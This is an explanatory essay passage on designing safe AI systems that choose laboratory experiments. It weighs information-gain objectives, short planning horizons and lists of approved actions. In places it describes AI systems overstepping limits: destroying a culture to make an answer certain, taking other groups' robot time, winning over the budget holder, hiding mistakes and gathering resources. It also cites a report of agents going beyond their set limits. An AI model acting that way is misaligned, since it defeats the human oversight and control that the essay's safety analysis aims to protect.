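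### Is information gain a goal about the world?

A program that chooses experiments to reduce its uncertainty seems to have a goal about itself, because that uncertainty is in its own probabilities. But it has to act on the world to reach that goal, and whether this is dangerous depends on the question it is trying to answer and the actions it can take.

Suppose someone asks a laboratory system whether a cell culture will still be alive on Friday, and the odds are even. A health test that is right 80% of the time provides 0.28 bits of information. Pouring bleach into the culture provides a full bit, because the answer is then certain. The usual formula for expected information gain assumes that an experiment does not change the answer. When a system can change the answer, rewarding it for reducing uncertainty also rewards it for controlling the outcome. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue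 that a system that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions could do well by making the world more predictable.

Asking which gene makes an enzyme is safer because no growth test can change the answer. The amount to learn is also limited, whereas an instruction to learn as much as possible about biology has no such limit. The laboratory began with 3.15 bits of uncertainty about its twelve candidates, and no series of tests can remove more than that. When tests are noisy, some uncertainty always remains, but it soon becomes tiny. A laboratory that is 99.9% sure which of two genes makes the enzyme has only 0.011 bits left to gain, so even a small penalty for each test would make it stop testing.

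Even for a fixed question, a system that maximized the information it gained over a long campaign and could take any action would have a reason to get more robots, more time or somebody else's samples. A system with the goal of making money would have the same incentive. The incentive is much weaker when the question is narrow and each test carries a penalty.

### Would looking only one step ahead keep a system safe?

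Bengio and colleagues mention short planning horizons as one way to stop AI systems from forming complex and dangerous plans. In the case of experiments, a system that scores only the next result gains nothing from buying a second robot for next month or preventing someone from switching it off tomorrow.

The table combines a limit on how far ahead the yeast laboratory's system looks with a limit on what it can do.

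| | It can run only permitted experiments | It can take any action it can think of |
|---|---|---|
| It looks one step ahead | Runs the most informative growth test | Might take another group's robot time for today's test, but has no reason to prepare for later ones |
| It looks many steps ahead | Sets up the chemical test early | Might win over the budget holder, hide mistakes and gather resources |

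Designers can easily defeat the limit on looking ahead by accident. If one permitted action is to write and run a program, a single step can contain thousands of smaller ones. A designer might also add an estimate of how useful each result will be later, which brings back the future term of the Bellman equation. A trained network may not need to look ahead while it runs. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chess network that proposes a move instantly but learned a form of planning in training.

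One-step selection also has a drawback. The loss seems small in ordinary campaigns, at least in the tests so far, but one-step selection would never identify the vial before testing the drug. People can often make up for this by setting up equipment themselves or choosing a better question, but doing so causes the delays that worry Barnett and Gillen.

Limiting the actions seems like the better option. A laboratory could let a program plan twenty experiments ahead, including the setup of the chemical test, as long as every step came from a list that people had approved. The laboratory would get most of the benefit of planning without letting the program invent new ways to reach its goal. The drawback is that overcoming an obstacle might require a step that isn't on the list. The program could then ask people to add it, as GPT-5 did at Ginkgo, which would take time but leave the decision to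 them.

Such a list protects people only if the system cannot get round it. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents had gone beyond the limits set for them to get a result. Telling a system to stay within the list is therefore not enough. The robots and computers that carry out its orders should refuse anything not on the list, however useful the system predicts it will be.
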